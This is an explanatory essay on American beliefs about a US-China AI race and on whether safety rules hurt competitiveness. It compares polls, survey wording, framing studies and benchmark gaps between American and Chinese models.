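# Correcting public misconceptions about the AI race and the trade-off between safety and competitiveness

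## The two claims and where they came from

The "AI race" is the idea that countries, above all the United States and China, are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence first. American politicians and executives often add the claim that rules to make AI safe would slow the country down and let its rival take the lead. Both claims involve questions of fact, which people can get wrong, and questions of judgement, on which well-informed people disagree. Anyone correcting public misconceptions about AI has to separate the two first.

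An American who tells a pollster that China is already ahead in AI and that new safety rules would only widen the gap is drawing on two separate beliefs. The race claim is that countries are competing to reach advanced AI first and that coming second would be a grave loss. The trade-off claim is that more AI safety, or more safety regulation, means less competitiveness. Neither implies the other. Joe Biden wanted both the lead and safeguards. In his January 2025 farewell address, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, he said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI and warned of new threats "unless safeguards are in place". A European manufacturer might resent the cost of safety rules without caring which country reaches advanced AI first.

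### Errors, values and forecasts

A misperception is a belief about a matter of fact that clear evidence contradicts. Much of what our American believes does not qualify, at least not yet. "China is ahead" could refer to patents, the best available model or the number of factories using AI, and nobody can check it until she says which. "Safety rules would widen the gap" is a forecast about rules that legislators may not have written. Past regulation gives some evidence on it, but a forecast that experts dispute is not a misperception.

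Her fear of coming second combines a forecast with a value judgement. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued in January 2026 that seeing AI as a race depends on whether one believes AI will be a "super weapon" that eclipses nuclear arms, and whether one believes the US and China are in a struggle for survival like the Second World War or a contest for advantage like the Cold War. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs, or oiip, takes the starker view that for these two countries AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post". A fact-checker could not point to an error in that view.

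Some beliefs about the AI race are factually wrong, and these errors can favour either side. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research group that argues for tighter regulation of large technology companies, objected to the claim that Chinese firms face no legal limits on using personal data, since China has a growing body of data protection law. The Chinese government stated in writing in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI, but an advocate of slowing down might believe it never had that goal. A person can give up either belief without changing her view of what her government should do.

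### Framings, survey experiments and the size of an effect

A correction tells people that a factual belief is wrong and gives them the evidence. A framing presents an issue so that one consideration stands out, without necessarily changing any facts. Suppose a legislature is debating a rule requiring companies to test powerful AI models before release. One writer describes the rule as a delay for American firms with Chinese competitors close behind, while another compares it to the inspection of a new aircraft. Both descriptions fit the rule, but the first will probably make readers think about rivalry and the second about accidents.

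Researchers test whether such wording matters with a survey experiment. They recruit, say, 800 people, randomly assign each to read one of the two descriptions, and ask everyone the same question about the rule. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in age, party and earlier opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text must be the cause. An ordinary poll cannot show this, because people who follow hawkish news may favour racing more than others do but may have favoured it before they followed that news.

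Since one survey may use a seven-point scale and another a scale from 0 to 100, researchers convert the difference into standard deviations, a measure of how far individual answers spread around their average:

effect = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose support for the testing rule averages 50 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is then a shift of 5 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the more effective description is more supportive than about 58% of the other group. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who read that description gives the more supportive answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

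Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small, and detecting it reliably takes a large sample. With 400 people in each group, chance alone produces a gap of 0.14 or more about one time in twenty, so a gap of 0.2 would be statistically significant. With 100 people in each group, the same threshold is 0.28, and a study would often miss a real effect of 0.2.

### From China's 2017 plan to late 2026

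On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the council wrote openly about rivalry, calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and saying it wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage". China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The council also admitted that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The timetable covered safety as well as industry, with the first AI laws and a capacity for security assessment due by 2025.

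American technology and defence circles took notice at once, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical 2026 history in the AI policy publication Transformer. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the contest alongside or above the space race.

The trade-off claim followed within a year. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified in the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data. Asked about privacy, he said that American companies needed room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition, or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* called this a slightly odd point for a privacy hearing. China had three billion-dollar companies that specialised in facial recognition and the US had none, but Quartz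 attributed that largely to the Chinese government's backing and its use of the technology for public surveillance.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, wrote in its 2021 report that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." According to Transformer, the commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

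Talk of rivalry then became routine in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked rivalry and linked unfettered AI development to American values, a link that several senators took up. At a hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

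Two months later the Trump administration made both claims official policy in its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan proposes to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws and speed up government purchases of AI.

In 2026 the two claims were also used in political campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had launched the year before, raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, which makes safety itself a reason to race. Yet Transformer also noted a press report that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on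 AI, with Bessent leading. By October the goal of the race had also become more ambitious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) deals with a contest for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, whereas the Chinese planners of 2017 had written about industries and research centres.

### How often the news described a race

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure how common this language was. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources, published between 2012 and 2020, and looked for four framings in the 125,567 that mentioned AI. An article counted under "Competition" if a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. The other three framings were "World Without Work"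 (the replacement of human labour), "Economic Gold Rush" (the promise of great wealth) and "Killer Robots" (autonomous weapons).

| Framing | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | In 2020 alone | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common framing, and in 2020 it occurred about as often as the other three together. But more than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four, and many were plain financial reporting. The search was also coarse, so the ranking of the framings is more reliable than the percentages. When Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles as a check, they found six that the search had wrongly missed. The same rate across all the remaining articles would mean roughly 2,900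 misses, nearly as many as the 3,207 articles the search caught.

"Competition" is also broader than the race claim. It includes rivalry between companies, and Google was the organisation these articles mentioned most. About 30 percent of the occurrences came from the press release distributors PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire. The database did not include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*, and the count stops two years before ChatGPT's release.

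The Competition framing peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan, then fell and levelled out. Journalists were therefore already describing AI as a contest before China's ambitions made it an obvious opponent. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that tougher language in foreign policy journals between 2012 and 2015 may have spread to general readers later, but a count of words cannot test this.

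### Strategic fear and commercial interest

People who defend racing say they fear a real danger. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China, and not the West, wins global dominance. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

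*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes such statements but sets out the reasoning behind them as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Each country can race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) or hold back. A country that races will win if its rival holds back, and will avoid certain defeat if its rival races too. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does, so both race, even if both would have preferred that neither did. This argument relies partly on the trade-off claim. Racing, as the paper describes it, means giving up some safety for competitive advantage. If safety didn't slow development, a country could have both, and much of the dilemma would go away.

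Some evidence suggests that the fear is sincere. He and Heeks (2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* and concluded that officials and policy commentators largely drive the story because they regard AI, with its civilian and military uses, as a key to national security. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds that the early writings of Altman and Amodei show a deep conviction that the winner takes all. Its suspicion is limited to companies that sell services against geopolitical threats and to their investors.

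The rival explanation is that race talk benefits the companies that use it. The AI Now Institute showed how industry had used it to oppose antitrust law and privacy rules and to argue for public money for AI. A press photographer photographed Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 testimony, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry lobby group argued that a set of antitrust bills threatened national security, and twelve former security officials signed a letter making a similar argument. *Politico* then found that all twelve had ties to organisations that had links to large technology firms or received money from them.

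Transformer reports that when California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety testing of powerful models, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on the Action Plan, and cited rivalry with China as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. Transformer also reports that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funds. One of the officials later decided that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

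These episodes show that companies made the argument when rules threatened them or contracts were on offer, but not that they disbelieved it. A claim that benefits the company making it may still be true, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Companies in the industry also want different policies. Anthropic cites the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, while the chipmaker Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

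The critics are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, co-wrote the study on which the Transformer article rests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also quotes his judgement that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That judgement concerns only superintelligence, so the 2017 plan, which announces a contest for industrial leadership, does not contradict it.

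### Race talk as a cause of racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised the alarm much earlier, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which treated the rhetoric of a race as a hazard separate from the race itself. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts, including China's ambitions and companies' competition for scarce researchers. They worried that a government or laboratory that believes it is in a race may cut corners on safety and oversight, and that the belief may make conflict more likely, whether or not the opponent is racing. They asked researchers to look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation instead. CSET's first study of AI rhetoric, in 2020, repeated part of the warning, saying that great powers that perceive an arms race could neglect investment in safety.

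The race claim is an unusual target for correction because belief in it can help make it true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China may not be racing to superintelligence now, but may still feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. So far the support for this is mostly reasoning, with occasional anecdotes. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

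## Finding out what the public believes

The share of people who appear to believe the race claim or the trade-off claim depends heavily on how a pollster asks. In one 2026 survey, three times as many Americans said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was. In another that year, twice as many put the United States ahead as put China ahead. Americans favored safety over speed by 71 points in one poll and speed over safety by 8 points in another. Someone who read only one of these polls could plan a correction for a belief that few people hold.

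### Who people think is ahead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) describes a survey of 3,488 American adults in late June 2026. Pew asked whether the US or China was more advanced in developing AI. Thirty-six percent said China, 12% said the US, 18% said the two were equally advanced, and 33% weren't sure. Women were more likely than men to name China (41% vs. 31%). AI chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to name China, but a smaller share of users were unsure.

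The London consultancy Public First put a similar question to more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, a "clear majority" in 11 of the countries said that China was ahead in AI capability and innovation. That may overstate the result, because Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share in Canada, Britain and France as "at least 40%", which sounds more like the largest group than a majority. Futurism reports that the exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the US, where 51% put their own country ahead and 24% chose China.

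Americans gave Pew and Public First nearly opposite answers in the same year. The answer options explain part of the gap, since Public First's American figures leave only 25% for "don't know" and nothing for a tie. But they can't explain all of it, because China would still have led by 36% to 30% if everyone who told Pew that the countries were level had named the US instead. The samples, the phrase "capability and innovation" or the earlier questions in the survey may explain the rest.

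A 2025 Gallup survey had results closer to Pew's. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank Eric Schmidt founded after his national commission on AI ended. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 22% of Americans thought the US was falling behind other countries in AI, 12% thought it was moving ahead, 34% thought it was keeping pace and 32% were unsure.

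In both surveys, about a third of Americans had no opinion on who was ahead, so they had no misconception to correct. It is not yet clear that the 36% who named China were mistaken, because Pew's question did not specify a measure of "more advanced". The next section compares the two countries on several measures. A question about the future is even less a test of knowledge. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports from the same Gallup project that just 15% were confident the US would have the most advanced AI in a decade.

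### How much people want to lead

Most Americans believe there is some kind of AI race. In a Gallup poll, 85% said global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. Pollsters have more trouble measuring how bad people think it would be to come second.

The research organisation RAND came closest when it surveyed 2,000 Americans in March and April 2025. It asked how important it was for the US to be "the world leader in AI development and use", and how concerned they would be if China held that position. On each question, 72% answered 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and nearly four in ten answered 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) calls this a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win.

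The two questions drew similar answers overall, but many people answered them differently. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between the answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who said they were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were no more or less worried about China. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to lead because they see an opportunity in AI, while worry about a Chinese lead comes from their general view of China. If so, teaching people about AI may do little to calm that worry. The survey can't show what teaching would do, though, because people already keen on American technology may have been more likely to learn about AI.

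RAND's "resounding yes" also calls for some caution, because respondents could rate one goal as important without giving up another. The same 2,000 people rated the importance of having someone monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, and 78% gave it a 6 or higher. Since 72% and 78% add up to 150%, at least half the sample must have rated both leadership and oversight that highly.

Measured support for American leadership in AI also depends on which answers are counted. Gallup found that 79% of Americans consider it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. In Pew's survey, 43% called American leadership "extremely" or "very" important and another 34% called it "somewhat" important. The combined 77% is close to Gallup's result, yet a writer could quote 79% to make the public look hawkish or 43% to make it look relaxed. Pew's responses also varied widely by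 party and age, with 54% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats, 56% of people over 65 and 26% of those under 30 answering "extremely" or "very" important.

Ratings are more useful when a survey covers several goals, because readers can compare them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. These ratings still don't show how much of one goal people would give up for another.

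### The trade-off questions side by side

Several organisations have asked people to weigh AI safety against speed or leadership. Gallup did so in its 2025 survey with SCSP. The polling firm Change Research polled registered voters on the trade-off in March 2025 and again in April 2026. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* describes the first poll, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes the second. TIME published a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development.

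Public First surveyed Americans about AI in May 2024. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) gives the results. Its foreword is by the director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, who wants the US to stay at the frontier. In September 2026, Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico*. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) covers a question from that poll about pausing AI, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) covers one about falling behind other countries.

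America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about limits on AI before and after raising the prospect of China becoming the world leader. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI threatens, commissioned a poll that Semafor reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026).

In the table, words in quotation marks come from the polls or the published reports on them.

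| Poll | Safety option | Speed or leadership option | Result, safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Maintain "rules for AI safety and data security", though AI develops "more slowly" | Develop AI "as quickly as possible", with fewer such rules | 80% to 9% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | "Strict rules to make AI safe and fair", though innovation slows | Fewer rules, though AI risk increases | 62% to 20% |
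| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, though the US may cede its lead to China | No stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules |
| AIPI, June 2024 (TIME) | "Taking a careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | "Moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
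| Public First, May 2024 (Dupont and colleagues) | Develop AI responsibly, at the cost of "letting other countries like China take the lead" | Stay "at the technological frontier" with the world's most powerful systems | 35% to 43% |
| *Politico*, September 2026 (The Express Tribune) | AI is "good enough"; pause development to reduce risks | Continue, because advanced AI could bring large benefits | 48% to 31% |
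| *Politico*, September 2026 (Goddard) | Accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind | Do not accept it | Split |
| America's New Majority Project | Limit rapid AI development | Allow rapid development | 66% to 19%; after the China prompt, 50% to 33% |
| Human Artistry Campaign, March 2026 (Jones) | Support AI guardrails (separate question) | Consider it important to lead China in technology (separate question) | Guardrails more popular |

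### Why the results differ

The widest gap in the table is between Gallup and Public First. Gallup gave each option a drawback, either slower AI or fewer safety rules. Public First gave a drawback only for responsible development, while its option for staying at the frontier offered the most powerful systems in the world and mentioned no danger. Opinion may have moved in the year between the two polls, but hardly by the 79 points that separate the results. Gallup also asked about maintaining rules, which may appeal to anyone who dislikes change, and didn't specify which rules.

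AIPI's careful option included a national security benefit, so a voter who mainly feared a hostile foreign power could choose it for that reason. The 75% in each party who chose it therefore includes people with quite different worries. When Public First put its question to the British, who had less of a lead to lose, responsible development came out slightly ahead, by 43% to 39% (Center for Data Innovation, 2024).

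Mentioning a rival usually lowers support for safety measures. In *Politico*'s poll, respondents preferred a pause to the benefits of advanced AI by 17 points, but they were split when slowing down might mean falling behind. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Trump voters were nearly even on the first question, at 44% to 40%, while Harris voters backed the pause by 58% to 28%. Support for international cooperation similarly fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the US to cede control over AI, according to a survey of 2,036 people by the AI governance nonprofit Fathom in early 2026 (Axios, *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 2026).

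America's New Majority Project offers the most direct measurement, because the same people answered twice. After they heard a prompt about China, support for limits fell by 16 points and support for rapid development rose by 14. The share choosing neither barely moved, from 15% to 17%, so the prompt doesn't seem to have worked by persuading undecided people. But no comparison group answered twice without hearing about China. Some people may have changed their answer because the pollster asked again, or because they guessed which answer the prompt favored. Giving the prompt to a random half of respondents would remove that doubt.

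Swartz's result is harder to reconcile with the others. In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 voters still wanted stricter rules even if those rules might lose the US its lead over China, so mentioning China does not determine the outcome by itself. Summaries can also easily blur what a survey asked. Swartz describes the downside of stricter rules in the March 2025 survey as American companies becoming less competitive globally, whereas Change Research's original post describes it as slower innovation. The survey may have asked about both, but an industry can innovate more slowly and still stay ahead of its competitors, so a reader needs the questionnaire to know which trade-off respondents were considering.

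Sponsors choose the wording of survey questions, and several got results they might have hoped for. But sponsors' preferences can't explain all the results, since the largest majority for safety rules comes from Gallup's survey with SCSP, which exists to strengthen America's competitive position.

Even a question that mentions no trade-off can get different answers depending on what else the survey covers. YouGov (2026) asked Americans in March how much various industries should be regulated, and 59% said that AI should be "much more regulated". Less than two weeks later, only 48% chose that answer in a YouGov survey about AI alone. Including people who wanted "somewhat more" regulation, the totals were 79% and 75%, so the context mostly changed how much more regulation people wanted. AI may seem especially unregulated when people compare it with industries such as utilities and tobacco.

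Questions that don't mention any downside to safety rules tend to produce the most lopsided figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards in the same month that *Politico*'s respondents split over falling behind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. The gap narrows when the question is about what the government will do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 41% expected federal regulation not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far.

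### The trade-off that the question assumes

Most of the questions in the table are forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick one of two goals and so assume that the goals conflict. The answers can show which goal people prefer if safety slows AI development, but not whether people believe that this trade-off exists.

Suppose that of 100 respondents, 35 would accept slower AI for safety, 30 want speed first, and 35 think that good safety rules wouldn't slow anything down. If a poll offers only a choice between safety "even if" it slows AI and speed first, the last group has no accurate answer. If they all choose safety, the poll will show 70% in favour of it, though only half of those people meant that they would accept slower AI. If they all choose speed, they will appear to oppose rules that they would support. Someone who had never connected safety rules with slower progress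 may also get the idea from the question.

Pollsters have a reason to make people choose between two goals. People who judge proposals one at a time tend to approve of nearly everything. Dupont and colleagues found majority support for ten separate AI policies, yet 60% of the same Americans agreed that the country should move cautiously before making new laws. When two goals really conflict, a legislator needs to know which one voters would give up.

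One remedy is to give a random half of the sample a third answer, "the country can do both." Comparing the halves would show how many people had been choosing safety or speed only because they weren't offered both. Pollsters have long asked people to choose between the environment and economic growth, and the same test would suit that question. No one seems to have tested this directly for AI safety and competitiveness yet.

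The nearest evidence is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters that kept one option fixed and changed the alternative. When the only alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to ban data centres from their area. When the alternative was a data centre under AI guardrails, 38% chose the same ban and 47% chose the guardrails. Support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's fell further, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory safety standards. Many people who seemed to want a ban evidently wanted rules of some kind. However, the data-centre guardrails included retraining for workers, so the drop in support for that ban does not measure the appeal of safety alone.

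A survey can also present the trade-off as an argument for people to judge. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found Americans receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. A forced choice would have shown the support for regulation but hidden that people also took the argument against it seriously.

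### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters to people's choices. The study appeared in July 2026.

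Each package was a proposal for regulating AI to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the regulations, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, after reading short passages on the benefits and risks. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

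People chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The 12 points understate the preference for safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so people could not choose between them by purpose. In the remaining pairs, safety must have won by about 60% to 40%, which is a clear preference but far weaker than Gallup's 80% to 9%.

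The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US and more modest in India. In China the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 7 times in 100. Left-right ideology made no difference to the choice. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable leaned further towards safety, and people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs leaned towards it less.

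People still had to choose between proposals, and no proposal could have both safety and innovation as its purposes. They could rate both kinds highly, though, and even the innovation proposals scored above the midpoint on average, so people who preferred safety had not turned against innovation. Some may also have picked safety because they think regulation is meant to protect people, and would look to research funding for innovation.

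Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that America's emphasis on innovation is out of step with its own public. However, none of the proposals in their experiment mentioned falling behind another country, the drawback that divided *Politico*'s respondents. The experiment therefore shows what people want from AI regulation when the race isn't mentioned, but not how much mentioning it would weaken that preference.

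### A model questionnaire

A short survey can avoid most of these problems by asking about values, facts and forecasts separately, and by accepting "not sure" as an answer to every question. The version below is for the US and lists the questions in the order a pollster would ask them.

| Kind | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How important is it to you that the US leads the world in AI? | Not at all, somewhat, very, extremely, not sure |
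| Value | How important is it to you that companies test powerful AI for dangers before they release it? | Same as above |
| Fact | Has the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI? | Yes, no, not sure |
| Fact | Does China have laws that limit how companies use personal data? | Yes, no, not sure |
| Fact | Which country's developers made the AI model that scores highest today on [a named test]? | US, China, another country, a tie, not sure |
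| Forecast | If the US required safety tests before release, where would that leave American AI companies against Chinese ones in five years? | Stronger, weaker, no real difference, not sure |
| Forecast | If China built AI that matches people at most tasks a year before the US did, how much would that harm the US? | Not at all, a little, a lot, severely, not sure |
| Value | Suppose the tests delayed each new American model by [one, six or twelve] months. Would you support or oppose requiring them? | Support, oppose, not sure |

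The two importance ratings come first, in random order, because asking about China beforehand could act like the New Majority Project's prompt and change the ratings. Only the three factual questions can reveal misperceptions, and they test for errors in both directions. Someone who wrongly thinks that China never announced its ambition may underestimate the rivalry, while someone who wrongly thinks that Chinese companies face no privacy law may overestimate how much American rules handicap American companies.

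The forecast about safety tests directly measures whether people believe in the trade-off, and they can answer that rules would help or make no difference. The results are best read together with answers to the final question, because someone who supports the tests is accepting a loss of competitiveness for the sake of safety only if they expect the tests to weaken American companies. Each respondent sees one randomly chosen delay, so the pollster can also measure how quickly support falls as the delay gets longer.

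After each factual question, the pollster should ask how certain the person is. Some people guess even when "not sure" is an option, and a wrong guess is closer to having no opinion than to holding a false belief. A correction has to persuade the people who are both wrong and certain.

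## Checking beliefs about the race against the evidence

In June 2026, 36% of Americans told Pew that China was more advanced in AI. They were wrong if they meant the best models or the computing power behind them, but probably right if they meant industrial robots. Either judgment needs a date because some of the evidence changes within weeks.

### "China is ahead"

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests into one index. On December 8, 2026, three American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) held all the top ten places, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

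In January the best Chinese model was only 4 points behind the best American one, but Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since then. It now gives more weight to unpublished questions and to agent tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. Some of the wider gap may therefore reflect weaknesses that Chinese models already had but the earlier tests missed. That is a less likely explanation for the latest increase, from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, when the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

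The belief was much easier to defend in July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the top Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) in tests by the evaluator Arena. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at "a matter of weeks". Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, guessed three to five months, down from six to nine months.

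Government testers in Britain and the United States then measured K3's hacking skills. In a simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the leading models took full control of the target 20 times on average, and K3 never did. But Chinese models had been gaining ground in hacking. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the British institute found that two earlier Chinese models trailed by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for such models through most of 2025.

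The United States has also led over the longer term. Before K3 came out, the research group Epoch AI calculated that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

### How a gap can be both 3% and eight months

In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind US models. It also cited Stanford's AI Index, which had put the gap at 2.7% in March. But in May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. CAISI's own results show how both kinds of figure can be right.

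| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
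| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

DeepSeek trails by an average of 3 points on the first three tests and 35 points on the last three. The mathematics tests are now too easy to separate strong models, because scores are capped at 100%.

To get one measure from such different tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with some level of ability and each task as a question with some level of difficulty:

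chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that DeepSeek solves 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.7% of the time, a gap of less than 4 percentage points, even though the difference in ability is the same.

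CAISI arrived at the eight-month figure by finding the older American model that DeepSeek V4 Pro most resembled. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its model was comparable to models only two months old, but DeepSeek had chosen the tests. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, and two of them used non-public questions that developers could not easily have trained their models on.

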